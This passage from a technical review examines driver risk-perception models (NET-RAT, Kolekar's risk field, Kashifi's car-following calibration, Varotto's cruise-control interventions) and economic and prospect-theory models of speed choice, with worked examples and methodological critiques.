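where $\rho_{jam}$ is the density of stationary traffic. A risk of 1 means that the gap is just long enough to stop in. The model limits the risk to between 0.2 and 5, then uses it in an equation for how speed changes over time $t$ and along the road $x$:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+V\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}=\frac{V_e(\rho)-V}{T_{relax}}-\psi(R)\,C(\rho)\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}$$

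The first term on the right moves the speed gradually towards its equilibrium value $V_e$ for the current density. The second makes drivers respond to faster or slower traffic ahead. $C(\rho)$ is negative and sets the normal strength of this response, and the sensitivity $\psi$ adjusts that strength for perceived risk.

Unlike the car-following models described so far, NET-RAT has a range of acceptable risk with a lower and an upper limit. Sensitivity is 1 within this range. Drivers react more strongly to traffic ahead when risk is above the range and less strongly when it is below. The limits come from the equilibrium speeds at slightly higher and lower densities, and the modeller chooses the width of the range.

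For example, suppose the edges correspond to densities 10% above and below the current one, and the average gap is 30 m. With the parameter values that Mohammadian and colleagues use, the acceptable range runs from 0.59 to 0.99:

| Average speed | Perceived risk | Sensitivity to traffic ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 13.5 m/s (equilibrium) | 0.76 | 1 |
| 20 m/s | 1.67 | 1.42 |

Risk above the range makes these drivers more alert, but it does not itself make them slow down to reduce the risk, as Fuller's drivers would. Sensitivity matters only if speed changes along the road. When everyone is travelling at 20 m/s with 30 m gaps, the second term is zero whatever the perceived risk. Traffic then slows only through the first term, and only at about 0.16 m/s² because the relaxation time is 40 s.

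According to Mohammadian and colleagues, the changing sensitivity links hysteresis and unstable traffic to perceived risk. It also makes the equations harder to solve, because with the switching rules they can't be written in the form that standard methods for fluids require. The main contribution of the work is two numerical methods that don't need this form. Within the acceptable range, the model reduces to an older one without psychology.

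NET-RAT cannot simulate the individual cars around an automated vehicle, but it could help show how a change in risk tolerance might affect a whole freeway, where simulating every vehicle would be slow.

### A field of risk that also steers

In their survey, Rahmani and colleagues object that risk-allostasis models cover only speed and following distance. *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020) partly addresses this objection with a simulated driver that uses perceived risk to steer as well as to choose a speed.

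The model spreads a "risk field" over the road ahead, along the path the car would take if the driver held the steering wheel still. The field represents the driver's belief about where the car might be over the next few seconds. At a distance $\ell$ along this path, the field has a height $h$ at its centre and falls away on either side in a bell curve of width $\sigma$:

$$h=p\,(\ell-v\,t_{la})^2,\qquad \sigma=c+(m+k|\phi|)\,\ell$$

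The field is highest near the car and falls to zero at the distance the car covers in the look-ahead time $t_{la}$, so it is longer at higher speeds. The steepness $p$ scales its height. The constants $c$, $m$ and $k$ set its width, which grows with distance and with the steering angle $\phi$. The field can widen by different amounts on the inside and outside of a bend.

Each place on or beside the road also has a number, called its cost, for how bad it would be to end up there. The cost is 0 in the driver's own lane and 500 on the ground beside the road, and other costs are set relative to these. The program multiplies the field by the cost at each point and adds up the results to get the perceived risk.

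The driver then tries to reach a desired speed while keeping perceived risk below a personal threshold. While it is, the driver accelerates towards that speed and follows the road. If the risk rises above the threshold, the driver first looks for a steering angle that would bring it back down. If there is one, the driver turns just far enough and keeps accelerating. If not, the driver takes the least risky angle and slows down.

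The last step is worth checking against the authors' published MATLAB code. In the printed version, the amount of braking depends on how much steering reduces the risk, so a driver stuck directly behind a slower car, with nowhere to steer, would not brake at all. Braking in proportion to the risk that remains above the threshold would avoid this.

Kolekar and colleagues base the threshold on Näätänen and Summala's theory rather than Fuller's. They argue that a driver who maintained a fixed level of risk would always return to one path, such as the centre of the lane, while real drivers drift within the lane. This objection is fair against a single target value but weaker against Fuller's range, because a driver could also drift within that range. The driver in their model speeds up to reach a desired speed, never because the road feels too safe. This fits the simulator experiments in which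 felt risk stayed flat at low speeds.

The risk field is a more plausible measure of a feeling than $vT/s$, because Kolekar and colleagues had measured its shape in an earlier experiment from people's steering and their own ratings of risk as they avoided obstacles. The other parameters came from one 25-year-old man, who drove a simulated track ten times normally and another ten at a faster pace. The model used the same risk field for both styles and changed only how he turned risk into speed and steering. This is a useful way to separate a lasting trait from a temporary hurry, but data from one driver cannot show whether it works for other people.

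The model reproduces trends from published studies in seven kinds of situation, including several that a car-following model cannot represent:

- On bends, the driver cuts the corner and slows down more when the bend is tighter.
- In a wider lane, the driver goes faster and wanders more from side to side.
- Beside a row of parked cars, the driver moves away from them. With parked cars on both sides, there is nowhere to move, so the driver slows down more.
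- Behind a slower car, the driver keeps nearly the same time gap at both speeds tested (12.5 and 15 m/s), although it is longer than the average in the comparison study.
- When a car approaches on a narrow road, the driver moves over and slows down.

One set of rules produces all this behaviour, which is good evidence that perceived risk can govern more than following distance. But Kolekar and colleagues compared the direction of each effect, not detailed movements. Some of the agreement also follows from the model's design. The simulated driver cuts corners because they made the field widen less on the inside of a bend than on the outside. Without this asymmetry, the car would stay in the middle of the lane.

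The threshold also causes some odd behaviour. After overtaking, the simulated driver stays partly in the other lane, because that is already safe enough. At an empty junction, the driver would speed up, since the extra road leaves less to hit. Kolekar and colleagues suggest adding an artificial cost to places such as junctions and the wrong side of the road, which means a modeller would have to specify some traffic rules by hand.

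Rahmani and colleagues' second criticism, that these models do not explain strategic interaction, still applies. The risk field includes the driver's uncertainty about their own car, but not about what other vehicles will do next. If two drivers modeled this way met at a narrow bridge, each would respond only to where the other car is now. Neither could slow down early to let the other through, or edge forward hoping the other would give way.

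## Estimating a driver's target risk from driving data

The gap a driver keeps depends on their target risk, their perceived capability and the demands of the road at that moment, but a recording shows only the gap. Suppose that felt risk is demand divided by perceived capability, and that demand is 1 divided by the time gap in seconds. A driver with a 2 s gap then faces a demand of 0.5. This could be a nervous driver in a hurry, with a perceived capability of 0.5 and a target risk of 1, or a confident driver who takes few risks, with a perceived capability of 1 and a target risk of 0.5. Both would produce the same recorded trajectory, so more accurate cameras would not help distinguish them.

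Kashifi's model separates the two by assumption. The desired time gap represents capability, and the risk sensitivity represents the driver's attitude to risk.

### Kashifi's calibration

Kashifi fitted the model to two sets of data. The first came from the driving simulator that Saifuzzaman had used to study distraction. Thirty-two people drove along a city street with a 40 km/h limit, once normally and once while talking on a handheld phone. They followed two cars that sped up to 35 km/h as the participant caught up. The recorded stretch was only 245 m long, which takes 25 s to drive at 35 km/h. Kashifi chose 22 drivers at random for calibration and kept the rest for validation.

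The second set came from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80. Kashifi kept pairs of cars that stayed together in the same lane for at least 60 s and whose speeds initially differed by at least 5 m/s. This left 396 pairs, 277 for calibration and 119 for validation.

The search minimised the root-mean-square error in the gap. It used the Whale Optimization Algorithm, which is modelled on the way humpback whales hunt and alternates between exploring widely and refining the best values found so far. Each run had 200 candidate sets and 100 rounds. The table gives the mean fitted values and errors, with IDM+ first in each pair and Kashifi's model second:

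| | Search limits | Simulator, normal | Simulator, phone | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 0.5–4 | 3.45 / 3.55 | 3.01 / 3.09 | 2.16 / 2.31 |
| Comfortable braking (m/s²) | 0.5–4.5 | 3.67 / 3.72 | 3.24 / 3.73 | 2.92 / 2.52 |
| Minimum gap (m) | 1–10 | 6.94 / 6.20 | 5.97 / 6.13 | 2.23 / 2.26 |
| Desired speed (km/h) | 36–120 | 79 / 79 | 79 / 78 | 97 / 99 |
| Desired time gap (s) | 0.2–3 | 1.29 / 1.29 | 1.68 / 1.55 | 2.06 / 1.65 |
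| Risk sensitivity (standard deviation) | 0–0.9 | 0.59 (0.30) | 0.60 (0.26) | 0.60 (0.29) |
| Smoothness, most common value | 1–4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Calibration error (m) | | 2.77 / 2.53 | 2.25 / 1.92 | 4.72 / 3.98 |
| Validation error (m) | | 3.63 / 2.63 | 3.21 / 2.32 | 5.32 / 4.81 |

Kashifi's model fitted better in every case. It reduced the validation error by 28% in both simulator conditions and by 10% on the freeway.

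The simulator result is hard to interpret because Kashifi does not say where the validation drivers' parameter values came from. If Kashifi used average values for all of them, an error of 2.63 m is surprisingly small, because the fitted desired time gaps had a standard deviation of 0.78 s, or 7.6 m at 35 km/h. If Kashifi instead refitted the parameters for each validation driver, the two extra parameters would tend to reduce the error even if the theory behind them were wrong.

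Some of the fitted values are also implausible. The mean desired speed of 79 km/h is about twice the limit on the simulated street. The leading cars never went faster than 35 km/h, so the data contain little information about how fast the participants would have liked to drive. A few values, such as a desired speed of 27 km/h and a minimum gap of 0.5 m, fall outside the published search limits, so the search must have used different limits for those parameters.

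### Drivers whose risk sensitivity has no effect

The mean risk sensitivity was almost the same in all three samples. This fits Kashifi's treatment of it as a lasting trait, which should not change when a driver picks up a phone. But the averages could also be similar because the data hardly constrained the parameter. The individual values varied about as much as values spread evenly over the permitted range, which would have a standard deviation of 0.26. The trait explanation would be much stronger if each driver had a similar value in both drives, but Kashifi reports only the averages and a few examples.

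For many of the simulator drivers, the risk sensitivity may have had no effect. In steady traffic, the driver settles at the longest gap that any of the model's three rules requires. With the average values from normal driving, the car-following rule requires 18.7 m at 35 km/h and the adaptation rule requires only 16.9 m. The driver therefore settles at 18.7 m for any risk sensitivity from 0 to 0.70. With the average values from the phone drives, a risk sensitivity of up to 0.64 would have no effect.

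One of Kashifi's examples has the same problem. Driver 17 went faster and followed more closely during the phone call than without it, and Kashifi interprets a fitted risk sensitivity of 0.51 as a sign of risk-taking. But the adaptation rule never controlled this driver's car during the call, so any lower value would have produced the same trajectory. The estimate shows only that the risk sensitivity was too low for the rule to take control. It is also close to Driver 8's 0.63, and Kashifi describes Driver 8 as risk-averse.

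### The trade-off between time gap and risk sensitivity

Drivers who do enter the adaptation regime present a different difficulty. The adaptation rule depends on the desired time gap $T$, the risk sensitivity $\delta$ and the smoothness $\gamma$, but for a given smoothness the first two matter only through one combination:

$$T_{eff}=\frac{T}{(1-\delta)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The example driver in the previous section, with a desired time gap of 1.2 s and a risk sensitivity of 0.6, settled at 1.63 s. The adaptation rule gives this driver exactly the same acceleration as one with a desired time gap of 1.63 s, the same smoothness and a risk sensitivity of zero. (In the full model, the second driver would switch to the car-following rule and also keep the minimum gap.)

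The next table shows the example driver, in the middle row, and two others who also stay in the adaptation regime in steady traffic. Their other parameters are the same:

| Desired time gap | Risk sensitivity | Steady speed at a 30 m gap | Braking if the leader suddenly slows by 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.77 | 18.4 m/s | 2.7 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | 0.60 | 18.4 m/s | 3.2 m/s² |
| 1.4 s | 0.36 | 18.4 m/s | 3.8 m/s² |

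In steady traffic, the effects of the desired time gap and the risk sensitivity are indistinguishable. They differ when the leader slows sharply, because the car-following rule then applies, and it uses the desired time gap but not the risk sensitivity. The driver with the highest risk sensitivity brakes least, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. Recordings of sudden slowing could therefore separate the two parameters, but the fitted values of maximum acceleration and comfortable braking also affect how hard a driver brakes and could hide the difference.

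The trade-off appears in the freeway results. When Kashifi added the new parameters, the mean desired time gap fell from 2.06 s to 1.65 s, yet the average driver's behaviour hardly changed. At 10 m/s, a driver with each model's average parameter values keeps a gap of 22.8 m in IDM+ and 22.4 m in Kashifi's model. In Kashifi's model, part of the gap comes from risk sensitivity.

Kashifi concludes that the new parameters do not significantly change the original ones, which therefore keep their meaning. In normal simulator driving, the desired time gap did stay at 1.29 s, but the adaptation rule would not affect a driver with the average values from that condition in steady traffic. On the freeway, where the rule would affect a driver with average values, the desired time gap fell by 20%. The data only weakly support treating 1.65 s as a measure of capability and 0.60 as a separate measure of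 attitude to risk.

Reporting the effective time gap would be safer. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, similarly combines the minimum gap and the desired time gap, which also trade off against each other, into an equilibrium time gap at 26.3 m/s. This ranged from 1.0 s at the 10th percentile of drivers to 2.4 s at the 90th. Most of the variation in the desired time gap was within drivers, so a phone call is not necessarily the cause of a change between one person's two drives.

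*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) checks for parameters that the data do not determine by setting each one to nine values across its search range, keeping the others fixed, and measuring how much the error rises. For Driver 17, this check would show that lowering the risk sensitivity makes no difference. But it would not reveal the trade-off with the desired time gap, because changing the risk sensitivity alone does change the gap. To find the trade-off, a modeller has to refit the other parameters at each value of the risk sensitivity.

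### Whether the better fit supports the theory

Kashifi acknowledges that the model's two extra parameters may make it too flexible for short or noisy recordings, and suggests fixing the smoothness at 4 in such cases. On the freeway, the model improved on IDM+ by 16% in calibration and 10% in validation, so some of the calibration improvement may have come from fitting peculiarities of the calibration data.

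Driver 8 provides the best evidence that the adaptation rule captures a pattern IDM+ misses. This driver kept a longer gap during the phone call, and IDM+ failed to reproduce it even with parameters fitted to that drive. Kashifi's model began in the car-following regime, switched to the adaptation regime as the gap shrank, and matched the recording much better. But the rule's equation does not include the phone call, so the better match cannot show that mental load caused the pattern.

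Because the same people drove in both conditions, a stricter test is possible. Kashifi could fit the model to each driver's normal drive, then refit only the desired time gap to the phone drive, keeping the risk sensitivity fixed. If risk sensitivity is a lasting trait, this version should predict the phone drive nearly as well as a complete refit. It should also do better than IDM+ with only the desired time gap refitted, and better than a version that gives each driver someone else's risk sensitivity.

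### The same driver under a heavier load

Comparing the same driver's behavior under different conditions removes the effect of lasting differences in skill and character between drivers. Saifuzzaman found that drivers slowed down and kept longer gaps during both handheld and hands-free phone conversations. Their speeds and gaps also varied more, which suggests they had less control. These results are consistent with drivers trying to limit their risk, but do not show what level of risk they were aiming for.

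Asking for a rating of felt risk at the same time would supply the missing information. Suppose a driver lengthens the time gap from 1.5 s to 2 s during a call, which reduces demand by 25%. If felt risk is demand divided by perceived capability, the rating can be interpreted as follows:

- If the rating stays the same, perceived capability has also fallen by 25%, and the driver has kept to the original target.
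- If the rating rises by 20%, perceived capability has fallen by about 38%. The driver is accepting more risk than before, or has not finished adjusting.

Now suppose the driver keeps the 1.5 s gap and the rating does not change. This driver has not noticed any loss of capability, but a model fitted to the gap alone could misclassify them as someone who enjoys risk. Driver 17 might be an example.

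These calculations assume that ratings are proportional to felt risk. In the earlier simulator experiments, ratings stayed nearly flat until speeds became high or gaps became short, so the ratings are likely to be most useful near the top of the acceptable range. Experience also matters. Kashifi cites a 2023 study by Kochi and colleagues in which inexperienced drivers tended to underestimate the difficulty of driving, while experienced drivers' perceived difficulty was closely related to the actual safety margin. In a dissertation, Kummetha set out to relate drivers' subjective assessments to their car-following and to add mental workload and situational awareness to the IDM.

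### When drivers override cruise control

Drivers who control their speed manually adjust it all the time, so it is hard to tell when felt risk has left the acceptable range. Adaptive cruise control makes this easier to see because it holds a speed that the driver sets or, behind a slower vehicle, a chosen time gap. As long as the driver does not intervene, the situation is presumably acceptable. Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling decisions of control transitions and target speed regulations*, used drivers' interventions to estimate the limits of that range.

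*Driver Behaviour during Control Transitions between Adaptive Cruise Control and Manual Driving* (Varotto, 2018) uses data from 23 BMW employees who drove 35.5 km of freeway near Munich at rush hour. The analysis covers 23,568 seconds in which cruise control was on and the radar detected a vehicle ahead, and it excludes interventions within 10 s of a lane change.

| Action | Number | Interpretation in the model |
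|---|---|---|
| Switched the system off | 55 | Felt risk too high |
| Lowered the set speed | 125 | Felt risk too high |
| Raised the set speed | 210 | Felt risk too low |
| Pressed the gas pedal | 106 | Felt risk too low |
| Did nothing | 23,072 | Felt risk acceptable, or too low but ignored |

The model estimates felt risk $F$ from the traffic situation:

$$F=1.76+0.043\,\frac{v}{s}+0.038\,\Delta v+0.25\,\Delta a+0.53\,n+\varepsilon$$

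Here $v$ is the driver's speed in km/h, $s$ is the gap in metres and $\Delta v$ is the closing speed in km/h. $\Delta a$ is the driver's acceleration minus that of the vehicle ahead, in m/s². $n$ is the number of vehicles that will cut in during the next three seconds, assuming the driver sees them coming. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random variation with a standard deviation of 1, which sets the scale for felt risk.

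The lower edge $L$ and upper edge $H$ of the acceptable range are

$$L=\exp(-0.125\ln t+0.337P+0.383\theta)$$

$$H=L+\exp(1.05+0.065\ln t-0.119P-0.071\theta)$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds since the driver switched the system on and $P$ is the driver's score for patient and careful driving on a questionnaire, relative to the average. The personal term $\theta$ covers other differences between drivers. It has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. These formulas give the following edges:

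| Driver | Time since activation | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 94 s | 0.57 | 4.40 |
| Average | 5 s | 0.82 | 3.99 |
| Personal term of −1 | 94 s | 0.39 | 4.50 |
| Personal term of +1 | 94 s | 0.83 | 4.40 |
| One point more patient and careful | 94 s | 0.79 | 4.20 |

A driver travelling at 87 km/h, 45 m behind a vehicle at nearly the same speed, has an average felt risk of 1.86, well within the range. The personal term moves the lower edge considerably but hardly affects the upper one, so a modeller has little reason to assign drivers very different maximum levels of risk. However, the estimate of the upper edge depends on only 180 actions, about eight per driver. The model also uses the same personal term for both edges, so it cannot represent drivers who differ only in the maximum risk they accept.

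### What the interventions reveal about risk

Closing speed affects felt risk much more than the gap does. Halving the gap from 45 m to 22.5 m at 87 km/h raises felt risk by only 0.08, and the effect of speed divided by gap is not statistically significant. Closing in on the vehicle ahead at 10 km/h raises felt risk by 0.38. The time gap did have a significant effect in an earlier version of the model, presented in *Continuous-discrete choices of control transitions and speed regulations* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2018), but a gap one second shorter raised felt risk only as much as an extra 2 km/h of closing speed.

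This is a problem for measures of task difficulty such as $vT/s$, which ignore closing speed. But cruise control keeps the time gap close to the driver's chosen setting, so the data include few gaps short enough to make the driver uncomfortable. The gap might matter more in manual driving.

The evidence for a lower edge is weak. According to the formulas, felt risk is below it about 10% of the time in the typical situation, but the driver responds in only about a tenth of those seconds. Varotto and colleagues suggest that drivers find it hard to notice changes when risk is low. Drivers may also have no minimum level of risk and sometimes just want to go faster. About three quarters of the gas-pedal interventions happened while the car was slowing down, and 65% while it was going faster than the vehicle ahead, so those drivers may have disagreed with the system's braking.

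Some interventions at the upper edge may not have been responses to risk either. Eleven of the drivers' 55 decisions to switch the system off occurred in the last 1,600 m before an exit, where the cars spent only 8% of the time. The model counts these as cases of excessive felt risk, but some drivers may have been preparing to leave the freeway. Similarly, the narrower range just after activation could reflect drivers correcting the settings rather than a temporary change in how much risk they would accept.

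Varotto tested the model on drivers left out of the fit. It scored 0.78 for distinguishing between the possible actions, where guessing scores 0.5. It predicted how much drivers would change the set speed less reliably. Varotto compared the model with a version that ignored the traffic situation and driver characteristics, so the result shows that these factors help to predict interventions, but not that felt risk links them to the driver's decision. Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2020) found in *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions* that speed fell after drivers switched the system off and rose after they overrode it with the gas pedal. This fits risk allostasis, but it also fits drivers only trying to reach a speed they like.

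The estimated range may not apply to people driving without assistance, because Varotto (2022) found that drivers were less likely to have a short time gap when adaptive cruise control and lane keeping were active. The edges of the range are also on a scale defined by the model's own random variation, so a modeller cannot use an upper edge of 4.40 as a limit on task saturation in another model.

A modified cruise control in a simulator could measure the upper edge more directly. It could slowly shorten the time gap until the driver brakes, and the driver could then rate the risk they had felt. Repeating the test while the driver does mental arithmetic would reduce their capability without changing the traffic. A driver with a stable maximum level of risk should then brake at a longer time gap but give the same rating. If the driver brakes at the same time gap and gives a higher rating, they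 are probably regulating distance or time rather than felt risk.

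## Modelling speed choice on an open road

Every car-following model described so far takes the driver's desired speed as given. With no vehicle ahead, the desired speed determines almost everything a simulated driver does, so a modeller needs to explain where it comes from. *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues, 2026) reports that most American drivers accept that excessive speed makes crashes more likely and more severe, yet speeding remains widespread. Drivers who know the danger presumably gain something by speeding, and the obvious candidate is an earlier arrival.

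### Time against risk

*Trade-Off Decisions in Selecting Driving Speeds* presents an economic model of speed choice. Each way of driving a trip has a duration and a probability of death or injury. Some ways are both slower and riskier than another, so no sensible driver would choose them. Among the rest, a driver can save time only by accepting more risk, and picks the combination they like best. Drivers differ in how much risk they will accept to save a minute. They also face different options, because skill or antilock brakes can make the same speed safer.

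A simple formula for the cost of a trip at speed $v$, in hours, is

$$K(v)=\frac{L}{v}+C\,r\,L\left(\frac{v}{v_r}\right)^{3}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the trip and $r$ is the probability of a crash per kilometre at a reference speed $v_r$. The crash cost $C$ is the delay, in hours, that the driver would accept to avoid a crash. The exponent of 3 matches a figure in *Analysis of factors influencing expressway speeding behavior in China*, that a 1% rise in average speed raises the risk of injury crashes by 3%. (For fatal crashes the figure is 4%.) It describes the average speed of traffic, so applying it to one driver is an approximation. The cost is lowest at

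$$v^*=\left(\frac{v_r^{3}}{3\,C\,r}\right)^{1/4}$$

As in car-following, assigning a higher cost to a crash has the same effect as exaggerating its probability. Halving either the cost or the probability raises the best speed by 19%.

Trip length cancels out of the model because the time saved and the crash risk both grow in proportion to distance. *Trade-Off Decisions in Selecting Driving Speeds* suggests that drivers may go faster on long trips, where the time savings are substantial. To reproduce that, the model would need drivers who value one saving of 20 minutes more than ten savings of two minutes.

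Few drivers do this calculation at the wheel. They may instead rely on rules of thumb from past trips, such as driving a little above the posted limit, and think about the trade-off only when conditions are unfamiliar.

### Perceived risk and fines

Tarko's trip-disutility model adds enforcement by assuming that a driver prefers the speed that minimises the combined burden of travel time, perceived crash risk and perceived risk of a ticket. The driver can misjudge both risks, so the model does not require full rationality. Tarko estimated it from the speeds of cars and trucks on four-lane rural and suburban roads in Indiana. The main influences on perceived risk were the density of intersections, development beside the road and the presence of sidewalks. The speed limit seemed to make slow drivers speed up as well as fast drivers slow down, so drivers may also treat it as information about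 the road.

This approach appeals to modellers because they can estimate psychologically meaningful parameters from ordinary speed measurements. But doubling all three burdens leaves the preferred speed unchanged, so speeds alone can be used to estimate only the burdens' relative sizes. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the same population of drivers uses all the sites.

Martin Schmidt-Daffy's prospect-balancing theory (2014) draws on prospect theory. The driver weighs going slower against going faster. The weight of each option depends on the subjective value of its goal, such as avoiding an accident or arriving on time, and a subjectively weighted probability of achieving it. In Schmidt-Daffy's simulator experiment, participants earned money for arriving quickly and lost money if they hit a deer. They drove more slowly than the speed that would have earned them the most.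 Their confidence in arriving on time and in avoiding the deer also differed from the true odds in a way that favoured caution.

This is better evidence than speeds measured at the roadside, because the experimenter knew the payoffs and the odds. The caution could still have other causes, such as a dislike of hitting even a simulated animal.

### A 10 km trip

As an illustration, suppose a driver can cover 10 km in 7.5 minutes at 80 km/h or in 6 minutes at 100 km/h. The probability of an injury crash on the trip is 1 in a million at 80 km/h and, by the cube rule, 1.95 in a million at 100 km/h. The driver considers a crash as bad as losing 100,000 minutes, or about 70 days.

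Under expected utility, with every minute counting equally, the crash risk adds the equivalent of 0.1 minutes to the slower trip and 0.2 minutes to the faster one. The totals are 7.6 and 6.2 minutes, so the driver chooses 100 km/h. If driving at 100 km/h also carried a 1 in 500 chance of a fine as bad as losing 300 minutes, the risk of a fine would add 0.6 minutes, about six times as much as the extra crash risk.

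The prospect-theory version uses the value and weighting functions from the junction example, with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters. The reference point is arriving safely at the planned time.

| Planned travel time | Value at 80 km/h | Value at 100 km/h | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | −4.1 | −5.1 | 80 km/h |
| 6 minutes | −7.3 | −6.5 | 100 km/h |
| Already 12.5 minutes late at departure | −35.5 | −35.8 | 80 km/h |

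The two rows differ only in the driver's plan. In the first, the faster trip gains 1.5 minutes, worth 1.4, but raises the crash penalty by 2.4. In the second, the slower trip means arriving 1.5 minutes late, which counts as a loss of 3.2. If the risk at 80 km/h is 1 in a million, the driver accepts a risk at 100 km/h of up to 1.5 in a million with time to spare and up to 2.3 in a million when late.

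The third driver sets off 12.5 minutes after the planned arrival time and will be 18.5 minutes late even at 100 km/h. Because the value function flattens for large losses, arriving 20 minutes late feels only slightly worse, so this driver slows down again.

If drivers can choose any speed, the first two do best at about 81 and 100 km/h, almost exactly the speeds needed to arrive on time. A plan that required 120 km/h would be too dangerous, so the driver would settle for about 95 km/h and arrive late. Prospect theory therefore predicts that arrivals will cluster around the planned time, which a plain utility model with no penalty for lateness does not predict.

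These results depend on the weighting function, which is unreliable for such small probabilities. Without it, all three drivers would choose 100 km/h. The plain model also needs adjustment, because its best speed is 179 km/h with the same crash cost. Raising that cost tenfold lowers the best speed to 101 km/h. *Behavior of Speed Choice Based on the Prospect Theory* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also compares the two theories in calculated scenarios and concludes that prospect theory is more consistent with drivers' behaviour. Calculated scenarios can show that the theories disagree, as they do here, but observations of drivers are needed to decide between them.

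### What late drivers do

*The Use of a Driving Simulator to Determine How Time Pressures Impact Driver Aggressiveness* (Knodler, Samuel and Fitzpatrick, 2017) compared three groups of 12 people. The control group drove normally. The others believed they would receive \$30 instead of \$15 if they avoided crashes and tickets and finished within a time limit. The "Hurried" group had 16 minutes, a time that all but the slowest control drivers had managed. The "Very Hurried" group had 14 minutes, which only the fastest control drivers had managed.

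| | Control | Hurried | Very Hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed near two crosswalks (mph) | 39.8 | 41.1 | 46.6 |
| Average gap accepted when turning left (s) | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Passed a slow truck | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 11 |
| Drove through a yellow light | 9 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 15 of 22 |

Only the Very Hurried group differed significantly from the control group. They began at a similar speed and drove faster after a quarter of the route, when an on-screen message showed how much of their time they had used. Prospect theory explains this well, because drivers who can meet a deadline at their normal speed do not face a loss. However, a driver who simply wanted the extra \$15 would behave the same way. Knodler and colleagues also point out that a crash cost participants no more than being late, which probably exaggerated the effect.

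Some of the statistical tests overstated the significance of the results because they treated repeated measurements of one driver as independent. An exact test on the numbers of drivers who passed the truck also gives a p-value of about 0.07, not the reported 0.029. The overall pattern is still plausible, and a time goal has a similar effect on real roads. In *A study on young male drivers' performance and cognitive shifts under time-reduction-goal* tasks, drivers with this goal finished 1.96 minutes sooner on average, mostly by saving time on stretches that traffic lights did not affect.

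The better evidence that people use a planned time as a reference point comes from outside driving. In a laboratory experiment, Bhui found that people working on a task valued their time much more highly once they had passed the finishing time they expected. They then sped up, even though their work got worse and they gave up earnings, which a simple financial incentive would not explain. In a driving version, researchers could tell participants how long the trip usually takes, vary that figure, and pay everyone the same regardless of when they arrive.

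### Speed as a result of felt risk

In risk allostasis theory, the driver on this trip would speed up until felt risk reached the preferred range, which can widen when the driver is in a hurry. Suppose felt risk is 25 on a 100-point scale at 80 km/h and 40 at 100 km/h. With a preferred range of 20 to 35, the driver finds 80 km/h acceptable but not 100. If hurry raises the upper limit to 45, both speeds are acceptable.

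A wider range permits the higher speed but doesn't explain why the driver would choose it. For that, either the lower limit must also rise or the driver must want to arrive sooner, which brings the value of time back into the model. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, like Kolekar and colleagues' model, needs no lower limit because it uses only an upper threshold. Its drivers reconsider their plan only when it stops being good enough.

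Motivation can also leave a driver tense at a freely chosen speed. In the simulator study *Fear and anxiety while driving*, participants slowed down when visibility was poor and when the experimenters raised the incentives for driving both fast and safely. Slowing down removed the emotional effect of poor visibility, as risk allostasis predicts, but not the effect of the conflict between the two incentives. A driver who regulated a single feeling of risk should have removed both effects. The other theories also have difficulty explaining why participants slowed down when the incentives rose. If both incentives rose in the same proportion, neither plain utility nor prospect theory with equal exponents would predict any change of speed.

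In the laboratory game in *The fast and the furious*, people repeatedly chose between driving fast, with a risk of an accident, and driving slowly. Those who had just had an accident were very likely to choose fast in the next round. If an accident raises felt risk, risk allostasis predicts that they would drive slowly instead. Players may have been trying to win back a loss, which would fit prospect theory, or may have believed that a second accident was unlikely so soon after the first.

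### A safer road with the same travel time

If engineers halve the crash risk at every speed without changing the length of the road, the plain model with the cube rule predicts that drivers who know about the improvement will go 19% faster. Their crash risk then falls by only 16%, because the higher speed offsets most of the benefit. Fines or fuel costs that rise with speed would make drivers speed up less.

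Prospect theory predicts a smaller response. The driver who planned 7.5 minutes speeds up from about 81 to 88 km/h, and the one who planned 6 minutes stays at 100 km/h. The second driver is already on time and would gain too little from arriving early to justify even the reduced risk of driving faster.

Under risk allostasis, drivers' choice of speed depends on whether the road feels safer. Removing a hidden hazard should not affect their speed, while a smooth, wide surface could lead them to speed up even if the crash risk had not changed. Tarko's model lies between these accounts because it uses perceived risk but does not specify whether this is a belief about crashes or a feeling.

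Melman, Abbink and colleagues (2018), in *What determines drivers' speed?*, tested what drivers hold constant when the road changes. They varied the lane width in a simulator and recorded skin responses as a measure of experienced risk, self-reported effort, and the time before the car would cross the edge of its lane. Any quantity that drivers regulate should vary with lane width when the experimenter fixes the speed and stay constant when drivers choose it. Drivers went faster in wider lanes, but none of the three measures met both conditions. The result counts against the idea that drivers simply keep felt risk at a target level, although skin responses may be too crude a measure of the feeling. It also does not establish that drivers weigh travel time against the risk of a crash.

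Giving drivers information about risk allows another comparison, because it can change their beliefs without changing the road. According to *Driving, Fast and Slow*, participants in a speed-choice experiment sped more and had more accidents when given quantitative information, possibly because it reduced their uncertainty about the risk. People who overweight small, vague risks would respond this way, but so would people who had simply overestimated the risk beforehand.

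### The time-saving bias

Drivers may also go fast because they misjudge how much time it saves. Stockholm University's *Mental models of driving and speed* describes the time-saving bias, which Ola Svenson first reported in 1970, in which people overestimate the time saved by speeding up from a high speed and underestimate the time saved by speeding up from a low one. Over 10 km, going from 30 to 50 km/h saves 8 minutes, from 80 to 100 km/h saves 1.5 minutes, and from 110 to 130 km/h saves 50 seconds.

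This explanation works without loss aversion or a target risk. In the plain model, a driver who believes every increase in speed saves twice as much time as it does will drive 19% faster, just like one who fears crashes half as much. The bias can also have the same effect as lateness. If the unhurried prospect-theory driver thinks driving at 100 km/h will save 3 minutes instead of 1.5, the value of that speed rises from −5.1 to −3.9, and the driver chooses it over 80 km/h.

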